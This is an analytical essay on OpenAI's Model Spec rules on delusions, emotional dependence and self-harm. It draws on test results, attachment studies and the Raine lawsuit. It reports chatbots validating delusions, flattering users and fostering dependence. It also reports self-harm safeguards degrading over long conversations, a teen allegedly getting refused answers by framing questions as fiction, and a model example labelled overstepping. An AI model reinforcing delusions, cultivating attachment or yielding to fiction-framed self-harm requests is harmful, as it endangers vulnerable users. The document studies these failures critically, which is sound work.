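OpenAI had also written two clauses about mental health. "Do not encourage self-harm" had the highest authority level but did not mention delusions or mania. In "Support users in mental health discussions", OpenAI told the model to acknowledge feelings, avoid being judgemental or dismissive, point to further help where appropriate, and never change or quit the conversation. The worked examples were about an eating disorder and suicidal thoughts.

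That advice is sensible for someone who says they feel worthless, but it is less helpful with a user who says he feels wonderful and has solved physics. He hasn't raised a topic related to mental health, so the model may not apply the clause. If it does, it must acknowledge his feelings without being dismissive, and OpenAI had not explained how to do this without accepting his theory. Another passage in the same edition said the model should act "solely to support the user's explorations without attempting to influence or constrain their conclusions". OpenAI meant this to stop the model from pushing an agenda, but it is awkward to apply to a delusion.

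OpenAI had rules against flattery, factual error and encouraging self-harm, and a careful reader could have combined them into a rule against confirming delusions. But no clause specifically addressed delusions, the situation in which the harm occurred. OpenAI's release notes for the September 2025 revision don't mention delusions either.

### The clause of 27 October 2025

OpenAI renamed the section "Do not encourage self-harm, delusions, or mania" and kept it at root level. Under the new text, the model should accept what a person feels, but not endorse or build on an "ungrounded belief" that could cause the person distress. The model should also try to recognise possible signs of delusion or mania and respond safely and with empathy.

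Three examples show how OpenAI wants the model to apply this. In the mildest, a user remarks that the newscasters on TV can read his thoughts. In the good answer, the model takes an interest, mentions that minds can find meaningful patterns in coincidences, and asks whether there have been times when the newscasters didn't match his thoughts. In the bad answer, it tells him that his account makes perfect sense.

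In the second example, the user says the newscasters are starting to stress him out and asks why they might be targeting him. The model should decline to give reasons, explain that stress can produce such experiences, and suggest talking to a clinician or a trusted person. The gentle answer from the milder case counts as having "minor issues" here because it ignores his distress. The model therefore has to judge the person's state as well as the truth of the claim.

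In the final example, which involves mania, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. Searching for flights is normally harmless, and a helpful assistant following the older rules would probably have complied. OpenAI marks compliance as a violation. The good answer mentions the lack of sleep, suggests rest and encourages the user to talk to somebody.

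These examples are specific enough to judge a reply by, but each is a single message with fairly recognisable symptoms. The logs collected by Moore and colleagues often contain delusions that a user and a chatbot developed together, about scientific discoveries or the chatbot's own consciousness. No single message in such a conversation is as clear a sign of delusion as a user saying that the television is reading his mind. A model could learn to respond perfectly to the newscaster example and still encourage a user who keeps proposing theories of everything over a long conversation.

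Under a general rule in OpenAI's October edition, the model should not let lower-level content, including its own previous messages, influence how it interprets higher-level principles. In theory, then, fifty earlier compliments should not make the next one more acceptable. The model may not see all fifty, however. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT truncates very long conversations, prioritizing the newest and most relevant information, and that users may not know which parts the model can still see.

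On 3 October, according to OpenAI's release notes, the company deployed a version of GPT-5 trained to respond better to distress. The new clause appeared on 27 October. OpenAI said in its announcement that it was making "longstanding goals more explicit". That may be true of the company's intentions, but the clause came after the retraining, so outsiders could not have used it to check the earlier model for this hazard.

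### OpenAI's estimates and test results

On the same day, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which gives figures on how common these conversations are and how much its models had improved. It covers psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, meaning attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. An undesired reply is one that does not fully comply with OpenAI's taxonomies, its written guides to good behaviour.

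| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Users showing possible signs in a week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies in live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Compliance in automated tests, August GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
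| Compliance in automated tests, October GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

The weekly figure for suicide counts users with explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators. Some users appear in more than one category, so the columns should not be added.

*An Echo Chamber of One* converts the percentages into numbers of people. Of 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. OpenAI's estimate does not separate users who arrived with psychosis from those whose delusions grew in conversation with the chatbot, so these figures do not show how many people ChatGPT has made ill.

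OpenAI also warned that rare conditions are hard to measure, because a detector that finds most real cases will also flag many healthy people. Suppose 300 of a million users are in a psychotic or manic crisis. A detector that catches 80% of them flags 240. If it also wrongly flags one in every 2,000 of the other users, it flags about 500 more, for a total of about 740, or 0.07% of users. In this invented example, about two thirds of the flagged users are well, and the detector misses 60 people in crisis. The true share could therefore be some way above or below OpenAI's estimate, which the company expects to revise.

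More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work by writing model answers, analysing responses, giving general advice or rating the safety of replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies in serious situations, and agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time. If half the replies were good, two raters guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so this agreement is real but modest. The experts' disagreement about roughly a quarter of the answers also limits how much confidence anyone can place in a compliance score of 92%.

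The improvement looks smaller when clinicians grade the replies. In the automated test for psychosis and mania, non-compliant replies fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. Clinicians found a reduction of 39%. The automated test used the August version of GPT-5 as its baseline and the clinicians used GPT-4o, which may explain some of the difference. OpenAI's post gives only the relative reduction for the clinicians' ratings, so many bad answers could remain if the original rate was high.

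OpenAI noted in the accompanying addendum to the GPT-5 system card, a document about the model's safety tests, that its tests for emotional reliance and for delusions, psychosis and mania had not existed when the August model launched. OpenAI ran them on that model afterwards. The August model scored 0.507 on emotional reliance and 0.273 on delusions, psychosis and mania, while the October model scored 0.976 and 0.926. The self-harm tests did exist at the August launch, and the August model scored 0.874 and 0.805 on them.

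The hazard was therefore missing from this set of release tests and from the Spec's explicit wording. OpenAI launched the August model more than three months after it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update and acknowledged possible risks to mental health. In October, it said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety testing for future releases. It did not publish a score below which it would hold a model back, so it isn't clear whether failing the new tests would block a release.

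OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling ideally, and it stressed that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The August model's 73% failure rate therefore applies to these selected cases, not to all conversations with delusional users. The selection may also favour the newer model, because a test made from an old model's mistakes may not include the new model's. OpenAI also used its taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its performance, which makes the gains hard to interpret, as it does for the sycophancy scores.

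The tests also leave out much of what happens in a long conversation. OpenAI reported over 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations, but this figure appeared under the heading of self-harm and suicide, and its chart concerns requests for instructions. OpenAI gave no equivalent figure for delusions, where conversation length probably matters most.

The method OpenAI describes is fairly close to hazard analysis. The company maps out types of potential harm, measures them, has outside experts review the definitions, changes the model and measures again. None of these steps requires a new invention or a particular number of victims. OpenAI applied them to delusions after the press had reported cases for months.

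### Tests of later models

*DelusionEval*, published in August 2026, tests whether newer chatbots still behave this way. The researchers built 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 users who reported delusional spirals. They gave these histories to current models and measured whether the models showed any of 16 behaviours associated with such spirals, using the replies the users had originally received as a baseline. They found that current chatbots still showed behaviours characteristic of delusional spirals.

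This design addresses two weaknesses in OpenAI's figures. The researchers, not the developer being tested, chose the material, and the model has to respond in the middle of a long real conversation in which another chatbot has already said the wrong thing. The test is demanding and arguably unfair, since a better model might never have let the conversation get there. But users do return to old conversations after an update, and they can paste old material into new ones, so a new model has to be able to contradict an earlier model's replies.

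Developers could also make the opposite mistake and build a model that treats every odd theory as a symptom. Such a model would be useless to novelists and insulting to people who are merely eccentric, and it might drive away people whom a chatbot could help. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved after using a therapeutic chatbot, compared with people on a waiting list. The milder newscaster example, in which the model asks a question instead of recommending a doctor, suggests that OpenAI considered the risk of overreacting.

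In August 2026, OpenAI clarified in the Model Spec how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. This may be more useful than the mental health clause when a delusion develops gradually, because a model can identify an unsupported claim even when nothing suggests that the user is ill. It can ask for evidence the first time a user mentions a supposed discovery.

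## Emotional dependence on a chatbot

A chatbot can also harm someone even if none of its replies are false or otherwise wrong. For example, a man who talks to ChatGPT every evening might find it kinder than his friends and gradually stop calling them. OpenAI wrote about this danger, emotional reliance, more than a year before it had a rule or a release test for it.

### From the first warning to the first test

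OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, an August 2024 safety report, discusses emotional reliance and people's tendency to treat machines as human. During early testing, OpenAI noticed users writing as though they had formed a bond with the model, for example "This is our last day together." These instances looked benign, but the company wanted to know how such effects might develop over longer periods. It thought GPT-4o's humanlike voice might increase the risk, and that a model that remembers details about its user could be both a compelling product and a source of dependence. Users might come to need other people less, which could benefit lonely people but damage healthy relationships.

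This description of the hazard is fairly complete, but it appeared in a chapter on societal impacts and ended by saying that OpenAI intended to study the matter further. OpenAI did not say how much attachment would be too much or name a test that later models would have to pass.

OpenAI did carry out the research, running automated classifiers in late 2024 on almost 400,000 ChatGPT conversations to look for emotional cues from either side, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. But this work was still not part of the release process when the sycophantic GPT-4o update went out, eight months after the system card. In its account of that update, OpenAI wrote that people were now using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, "something we didn't see as much even a year ago", and that this had not been a primary focus. Its testers had already seen signs of attachment by August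 2024, though the amount of such use may well have surprised the company.

OpenAI did not add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests until October 2025, fourteen months after the warning. The classifiers could have served as a rough test in the meantime, since a developer can use them to compare how often a new model and the old one use pet names. But someone would have had to decide what count was too high, and OpenAI's research did not set a threshold.

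### The studies of March 2025

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies in March 2025. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), ran classifiers on over 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. It focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users speak with ChatGPT aloud. The researchers compared "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day, with a random sample of voice users. They also received 4,076 replies to a survey.

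Even among the power users, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. In the top tenth, emotional cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. The researchers tracked about 6,000 power users for up to three months and found that most changed little, while small groups showed more or fewer cues over time. They could not tell whether the chatbot or events in those users' lives had caused the increases.

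The hazard is easy to miss when it is concentrated in a few users. If one user in a hundred became a full point more dependent on a five-point scale and nobody else changed, the average would rise by only 0.01. A company that looked only at averages would reasonably conclude that nothing had happened.

The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. There were nine groups, one for each combination of mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or any subject the participant liked). The table shows how each of the four outcomes was related to daily time with the chatbot, after adjusting for the participant's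 earlier score.

| Outcome | Scale | Average when first measured | Coefficient for daily time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | 2.22 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0–5 | 3.23 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1–5 | 1.45 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use of the chatbot | 1–5 | 1.20 | +0.04 |

People who spent longer with the chatbot did worse on all four outcomes. But the researchers had not assigned the amount of time, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more. Participants who socialised less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more, which is some evidence of this. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.217, so time accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change.

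The features the researchers did assign had less alarming effects. After adjusting for time spent, participants who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, and the engaging voice was associated with the lowest dependence. These advantages faded with heavier use. Among heavy users, the neutral voice, designed to sound professional and emotionally distant, was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones.

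Participants as a whole ended the month a little less lonely and also socialised a little less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so both changes could be seasonal. It was also a mild test of the hazard, because people used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes.

### Later evidence, for and against

In randomised trials with 3,534 people, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user by adjusting the model's internal activity. Over four weeks, users enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less but showed growing signs of attachment and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship. Psychologists call this a separation of "liking" from "wanting", and it is one way people become dependent on things. Four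 weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, and blocked more than thirty assistants with software. They randomly assigned about half the participants to abstain for two weeks and the rest for one day. Loneliness fell slightly more in the two-week group (by 0.10 standard deviations), and these participants also saw more people in person. They were still less lonely than the others two weeks after the experiment ended, although only 442 people answered that final survey. The researchers found no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing.

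Of these participants, 84% used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some wrote that without AI they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. So a chatbot may reduce human contact just by being the easiest place to ask a question, even when users feel no affection for it. The participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so their expectations may explain part of the result.

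The evidence on companion chatbots, which people use mainly for company, covers longer periods but is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who remained heavily engaged reported lower wellbeing, and less time with other people seemed to explain most of the link. But the statistical effects were very small, and the second survey measured chatbot use, human contact and wellbeing at the same time. Someone who becomes depressed may withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot more, which would produce the same pattern.

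There is also decent evidence that chatbots help people. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube or writing a journal. In another study it covers, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer worked better than texting with the AI. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, a student wellbeing app, in which users' positive mood and sense of belonging improved. The trial shows that a chatbot designed to support wellbeing can do good, but it doesn't show that a general assistant does.

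People in romantic relationships with chatbots also report benefits. The young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) felt understood and supported, and some relied on their companions between therapy sessions. One man, who had used medication to cope with anxiety and exams, gave up both medication and therapy after his AI companion helped him manage stress and suggested ways to improve his physical wellbeing. He described this as an improvement, and he may be right, but a doctor would want to know much more before agreeing.

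The findings make it likely that heavy use leaves some people more isolated, but they do not show that the average user suffers much. Differences between users may matter more than the average effect. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, concludes that identical systems intensify users' existing emotional states, with good, neutral or bad results.

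### Why a rule is hard to write

Most rules in a model specification apply to individual replies. A reader can look at bomb-making instructions and see that the model should not have given them. With emotional dependence, a kind reply that is harmless on the first evening can be part of a problem on the sixtieth. Phang and colleagues write that harms from repeated use "may not be discernible from interactions with the model alone". For example, the conversation does not show that a user turned down a dinner invitation to keep talking, unless he mentions it.

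Banning warmth would not solve the problem either. Users want it, it seems to do some of them good, and the March 2025 trial gives little reason to think that a colder chatbot would be safer. A rule against long conversations would affect a man who has stopped ringing his friends, but also a student revising for an exam.

Commercial incentives make this worse. When OpenAI tested the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it counted return visits as a good sign, and dependent users return reliably. If users can want a chatbot more while liking it less, as in the steering experiments, return visits can rise even as enjoyment falls. Asking users how much they like the chatbot doesn't fully solve this. In the same experiments, moderately relationship-seeking models scored highest on both enjoyment and attachment. A company that tuned its model for enjoyment alone could therefore unintentionally end up close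 to the setting that produces the most attachment.

### "Respect real-world ties"

OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to the Model Spec on 27 October 2025. The document already had a sycophancy rule that covered flattery, but nothing in it specifically addressed a chatbot that displaces other people in a user's life.

Under the clause, the model should support the user's connection to the wider world, even if the user sees it as a kind of companion. It may not engage in any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions and interpersonal relationships". It should help the user deal with the world independently, without making decisions for them. It also may not proactively escalate closeness through "undue emotional familiarity" or flirtation.

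OpenAI illustrates the clause with four short examples:

- A user is developing romantic feelings for the model and asks if that is okay. The good answer is that it is, provided the feelings don't harm his real relationships or make him withdraw from what matters in life. In the bad answer, the model claims a special connection and says it sees him as others never could.
- A user wants to stop talking to all her friends. The model should sympathise, point out that this might leave her lonelier, and ask if she has told them how she feels. It should not agree that people let you down and offer itself as the alternative.
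- A user asks if she should break up with her boyfriend. The model should help her think about what has changed, and should not answer yes.
- A user feels a little lonely tonight. The model can offer to talk, but it should not wish it could hold him or tell him how special he is.

Because the clause is at root level, a company that builds a companion app on OpenAI's model cannot instruct it to make customers jealous of their friends' company, and a user cannot instruct it to play a possessive partner. But the clause does not forbid attachment. In OpenAI's preferred answer to the first example, the model tells the user that his feelings are okay on certain conditions. The ban on escalation covers what the model does "proactively", which leaves some room for it to return affection when the user asks.

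An evaluator could check much of this from single replies. Two readers would usually agree on whether the model claimed an exclusive bond, encouraged the user to drop a friend, decided the break-up or started flirting. Searching for forbidden phrases would not work, however, because good and bad replies can use similar words and differ in what surrounds them. The bad reply to the lonely user includes "I'm always here for you". In a sample of good behaviour that OpenAI published the same day, a user prefers talking to AIs over real people. The model tells him "I can be here anytime you want to think out loud", but also that he deserves connection with others.

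The ban on relationships that undermine the desire for human company is much harder to test, because it concerns what happens to a person over months, and a simulated user has no friendships that a model could affect. OpenAI's October tests, on which the newer GPT-5 scored far better than its predecessor, graded responses to challenging conversations, so a model could do well on them while its users slowly withdrew from other people. To test this ban properly, a developer would have to follow real users over time, as Zhao and colleagues did.

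OpenAI could make the clause easier to check by naming patterns that build up over time. For example, if a user mentions for the third time that he has cancelled plans to keep chatting, the model should raise it. An evaluator could include this in a long test conversation and mark the result pass or fail. The rule would depend on the model remembering the first two occasions, so it would have to cover the memory feature as well as the model.

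The clause probably does little about the displacement that Zhao and colleagues found. All four examples concern feelings or relationships, and none involves a user who asks ChatGPT how to fix a tap when he would once have phoned his father. A model that told him to phone his father instead would be very annoying, and it is not obvious that OpenAI should want one.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Fang and colleagues' scale for emotional dependence includes distress at being separated from the chatbot. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, separating many users from the older model at once. Protests led the company to restore GPT-4o, which it then retired in February 2026.

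OpenAI had some reason to expect the reaction. In its November 2024 survey, both power users and ordinary voice users appeared sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and power users reported slightly more distress. In a study by Laestadius and colleagues, summarised in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), users of Replika, an older companion chatbot, also described intense loss when the company's decisions abruptly changed or ended the relationship.

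Enough people cared about GPT-4o for their protest to make OpenAI reverse a decision about its most important product, but we can't tell from the protest how many of them were emotionally dependent on the model. Some may have missed its writing style or built their work around it, and people who felt the loss privately may not have protested. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or more than a million people, showed signs of heightened attachment. That estimate is a better guide to scale, though it is also uncertain and doesn't separate GPT-4o from other models.

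The withdrawal also showed that removing a model can hurt people who have become attached to it, a harm that no rule about the model's replies could prevent. Once people were attached, OpenAI had to either hurt them or keep a model it knew was more sycophantic than its replacement. The Spec does not cover product decisions such as retiring a model. OpenAI should have considered that choice before so many people became attached, when it was still describing the evidence as benign.

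### The objection from autonomy

Many people who protested would say that their attachment was none of OpenAI's business. Adults choose unsuitable partners, join monasteries and spend their evenings on video games, and software companies don't usually intervene. OpenAI accepts much of this reasoning. It prefers to put as many of the Spec's instructions as possible at guideline level, the weakest, to "avoid being paternalistic". A root-level rule about a person's private relationships is an exception to that preference. *Irresponsible Counselors* also describes research by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but more problematic use, and it is not clear that anyone should intervene in such cases.

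One reply is that the clause restricts the model, not the user. He can still love the model, talk to it all night and ignore its suggestion to call a friend. But he cannot get a model that tries to keep him away from other people, and few would defend a company's right to sell such a model to someone who hadn't asked for it.

A second reply is that the product may have shaped the preference it now satisfies. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) supports both sides. According to its title, such support is better only when people choose it, but it shifts their preferences even when they don't. If using a chatbot changes whom people want to talk to, their later wish for more of it is weaker evidence that it is good for them. But novels, friends and churches also change what people want, so this argument justifies some caution but doesn't settle how much a developer may restrict.

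The autonomy objection is weak against the ban on proactive escalation, because a user who wants flirtation can ask for it. It is stronger against OpenAI's rule forbidding an exclusive relationship even when a well-informed adult explicitly requests one. OpenAI could have made that rule a default that adults can switch off, while keeping it fixed for minors. The argument for keeping it at root level is that the people most likely to switch it off include those it is meant to protect, and the model usually cannot identify them.

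## Self-harm conversations with minors

OpenAI's Model Spec did not cover emotional dependence until October 2025, but it covered self-harm from its first version, published in May 2024. In that version, OpenAI told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm, and neither users nor developers could override the rule. In April 2025, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had been talking to ChatGPT about suicide for months, took his own life. His parents hold ChatGPT partly responsible.

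The specification already had a relevant clause at the highest authority level, so a missing clause can't explain this case. If the parents' account is broadly right, that clause failed many times with the same user because of its wording, how OpenAI trained and tested the model, or the product around it.

### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

Megan Garcia brought the earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, against the company and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her son Sewell Setzer had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. She alleged that Character Technologies had built a product that made children dependent and drew them into sexualised conversations, and had released it without adequate safeguards or warnings.

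Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. The judge rejected that argument and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so a jury is unlikely to decide what part the chatbot played in Sewell's death.

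Character.AI's behaviour is hard to compare with a written rule because users create many of its characters, and what they write partly determines how those characters behave. The Raine case is more useful for this comparison because OpenAI's rules are public.

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first lawsuit of its kind against OpenAI, also naming its chief executive, Sam Altman. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated their son from the people who loved him, and that Altman had brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to compete with Google. According to the complaint, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2025), the earlier launch "made proper safety testing impossible". The Raines want OpenAI to verify users' ages, require parental consent for minors, and automatically end conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm.

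The complaint relies heavily on Adam's chat history. Fortune (2025) reported that he mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. That ratio is limited evidence against ChatGPT, because a reply that urges someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. The 377 messages that OpenAI's own systems classed as self-harm content are stronger evidence. ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

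*OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI has denied the allegations. In its November 2025 answer to the court, the company wrote that Adam had been at risk before he began using ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if all of this is true, the family could still be right about the other conversations. The terms required minors to have a parent's consent, but this protected OpenAI more than Adam because the company didn't check whether they had it.

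In October 2025 the family amended its complaint. According to *News Alert* (2025), a summary written from the family's side, the amendment changed the legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. The family now argued that OpenAI had twice removed suicide safeguards to increase engagement, and it cited the Model Spec as its evidence. The family has asked for a jury trial.

### Three versions of the clause

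The central sentence of the self-harm clause, that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm", is the same in all three editions. The text around it changed:

| | May 2024 | February 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the ban | Inside the rule on information hazards, next to weapons | Own section, under "Take extra care in risky situations" | Own section, now also about delusions and mania |
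| Authority | Rule, no override | Platform (then the highest level) | Root (the highest level) |
| Help the model must offer | Crisis resources when applicable, as a default | As part of the ban: tell the user they are not alone; urge immediate help if danger is imminent | The same, and also when the risk is only implied |
| Leaving the conversation | "should not change or quit" (default) | "never change or quit" (user-level default) | Unchanged |

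In the February edition, OpenAI (2025) illustrated the ban with a user who asks outright for ways to die. The model refuses, gives a helpline number and offers to keep listening. People in danger are often less direct. In October OpenAI (2025) extended the clause to indirect statements, such as a remark that everyone would be better off if the user went away. It also added an example in which a user who has lost his job and can't pay his rent asks where to buy an ordinary household item. The model should notice the risk and respond to it. If it only names a shop, that counts as a violation.

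The earlier clause was therefore somewhat narrow. OpenAI also told the model to consider context, so a careful reader could have applied the clause to hints, but no example in the self-harm section showed how. This matters less in Adam's case because, by his family's account, he was often explicit.

### Did OpenAI weaken the rule?

The family's first charge concerns a change OpenAI made in May 2024. In guidelines from July 2022, quoted by TIME, OpenAI had told its trainers to refuse conversations about self-harm with a reply such as "I can't answer that." The first Model Spec, released five days before GPT-4o launched, replaced this with an instruction not to change or quit the conversation.

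The family can fairly call that change a reversal. *News Alert* goes further and wrongly describes staying engaged as the primary directive and the ban on encouraging self-harm as a secondary one. OpenAI put the ban among its rules, which nobody could override, and the instruction to stay engaged among its defaults.

Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that the two instructions contradict each other. Strictly speaking, they are compatible, because a model can refuse to describe methods and still keep talking, as it does in OpenAI's February example. There is also a decent reason to keep talking. Someone who admits to suicidal thoughts and is told "I can't answer that" may conclude that nobody wants to hear about it, and OpenAI lists changing the subject as a violation for roughly this reason. Edelson's criticism is stronger if he means that the two instructions are difficult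 to follow together, since a model that keeps talking after it refuses has to get every later reply right as well.

It is also unclear how much the May 2024 text affected GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote in that draft that it had not yet used the Spec in its current form, although parts came from documents it had used in training. If the instruction to stay was one of those parts, it may have shaped GPT-4o well before publication. Otherwise, GPT-4o, which launched five days after the draft was published, can hardly have learned it from the Spec. The published text doesn't show whether the instruction was used in training, but internal training documents could.

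The second charge is that OpenAI weakened the rule again in February 2025, two months before Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025), the amended complaint alleges that the revision removed suicide and self-harm from a list. *News Alert* says this was the list of disallowed content, which still included intellectual property. It claims that OpenAI replaced the ban with a weaker instruction to take care in risky situations and try to prevent "imminent" harm.

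The specification's text mostly contradicts the family on this point. "Take extra care in risky situations" is only a heading. The section under it, "Do not encourage self-harm", has the old wording and the highest authority level. The sentence about imminent harm is in a separate section, whose examples include a gas leak and a chainsaw. It adds a duty to step in and does not limit the ban on encouraging self-harm. In the overview, OpenAI also used a request for self-harm instructions as an example of one that a model should not simply follow.

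OpenAI moved self-harm out of the group of rules about prohibited and restricted content. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the 2024 draft, had proposed separating self-harm from catastrophic weapons because one of the two rules needed to be far more robust to workarounds. The move also closed a loophole. In May 2024 OpenAI had written that, notwithstanding its rules, the model should never refuse to transform or analyse material the user supplied, which on paper included text about self-harm. In February 2025 it limited this exception to restricted and sensitive content, and self-harm no longer belonged to either category.

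The family's charge would be stronger if OpenAI's filters or human raters had used the list of disallowed content, because removing an item could then have changed what they let through. The Spec doesn't show whether they used it, but evidence in the lawsuit might.

One change in February does support the family. OpenAI replaced "should not change or quit" with "never change or quit", and told the model to help users feel heard rather than focus on "fixing" the problem. *News Alert* summarises this guidance as acknowledging emotion, reassuring and continuing. This summary omits the crisis resources and the warning against unrealistic reassurance, but the text does lean towards keeping the conversation going.

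*News Alert* also links the revision to Adam's use of ChatGPT, which grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to 200 in March and 300 in April. The share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. The summary calls this a tenfold increase, but because the total also grew, the daily number of such chats rose from perhaps one to about 51. These figures are an alarming description of a boy in trouble, but they are weak evidence about the Spec, because a new edition does not change a deployed model on the day it appears, and a worsening illness would produce the same increase.

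According to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*, OpenAI declined to discuss the specifics of the amended claim and said it continuously refines its systems, which doesn't address the charge. The company could have pointed out that the ban never changed, but then it would have had to explain why ChatGPT didn't follow it.

### Why the ban did not hold

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can degrade in long ones. It gave the example of a model that correctly suggests a helpline when a user first mentions suicide but, after many messages, gives an answer that breaks the rules. Fortune reported that the company promised to strengthen safeguards for longer conversations in a future update.

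Some failures would occur even without any degradation. Suppose a model handles 99% of messages about self-harm correctly. A user who sends 51 such messages a day, the family's figure for April, will get a bad answer about every other day. If each bad answer stays in the conversation and makes the next more likely, the rate will rise. Truncating a very long conversation can also remove an early disclosure that would make a later, vaguer question alarming.

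The Spec's wording is a secondary problem here. As written, the model's earlier replies should not have affected how it interpreted the ban. OpenAI also tested its models on suicide before release, but its admission suggests that the tests didn't adequately cover the models' behavior a hundred messages into a conversation. For a user like Adam, that is not much better than no testing. The wording bears some blame for "never quit", because OpenAI gave no guidance on what should change when a user keeps returning to the subject. The model could, for example, have become more insistent about involving a parent.

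The family alleges that Adam got answers ChatGPT would otherwise have refused by presenting his questions as research for a story. The specification was partly at fault. In February OpenAI told the model to comply with roleplay and creative requests without imposing an objective point of view, and generally to assume that users mean well. The ban on enabling self-harm outranked both instructions, but the self-harm section had no example of a request framed as fiction, so the model had to work out when a story was only a cover.

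A novelist may have good reasons to write about suicide, so OpenAI could not sensibly ban the subject. It could have distinguished between describing what happens to a character and giving practical information that would be just as dangerous outside the story. Applying that distinction doesn't require guessing the writer's motives.

ChatGPT had no reliable way of knowing that Adam was 16, since OpenAI relied on what users told it. The Spec couldn't have fixed that fault in the product. But even if the model had known his age, the Spec had no dedicated section on how to treat teenagers. By October 2025, the system level of authority allowed OpenAI to vary some rules by a user's age, and OpenAI added rules for teenagers in December.

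OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of Adam's messages, and his parents allege that nobody intervened. The Los Angeles Times described their claim that the company could identify and stop dangerous conversations. If the numbers are right, detection worked at least some of the time, but no person or automatic process acted on the flags.

The model could not have filled this gap under its own rules. In a February example about a stranger outside a user's home, the model announces that it is contacting the police, and OpenAI labels this "overstepping". The label is sensible, since a chatbot that calls the police on its own initiative could do a lot of damage. But somebody else then has to decide when to step in, and the Spec doesn't cover that decision.

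OpenAI has two reasonable objections to human intervention, privacy and scale. In August 2025 it said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and people might well stop confiding in ChatGPT if they feared a police visit. OpenAI later estimated that roughly 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the work would take 100,000 hours a week, or about 2,500 full-time staff.

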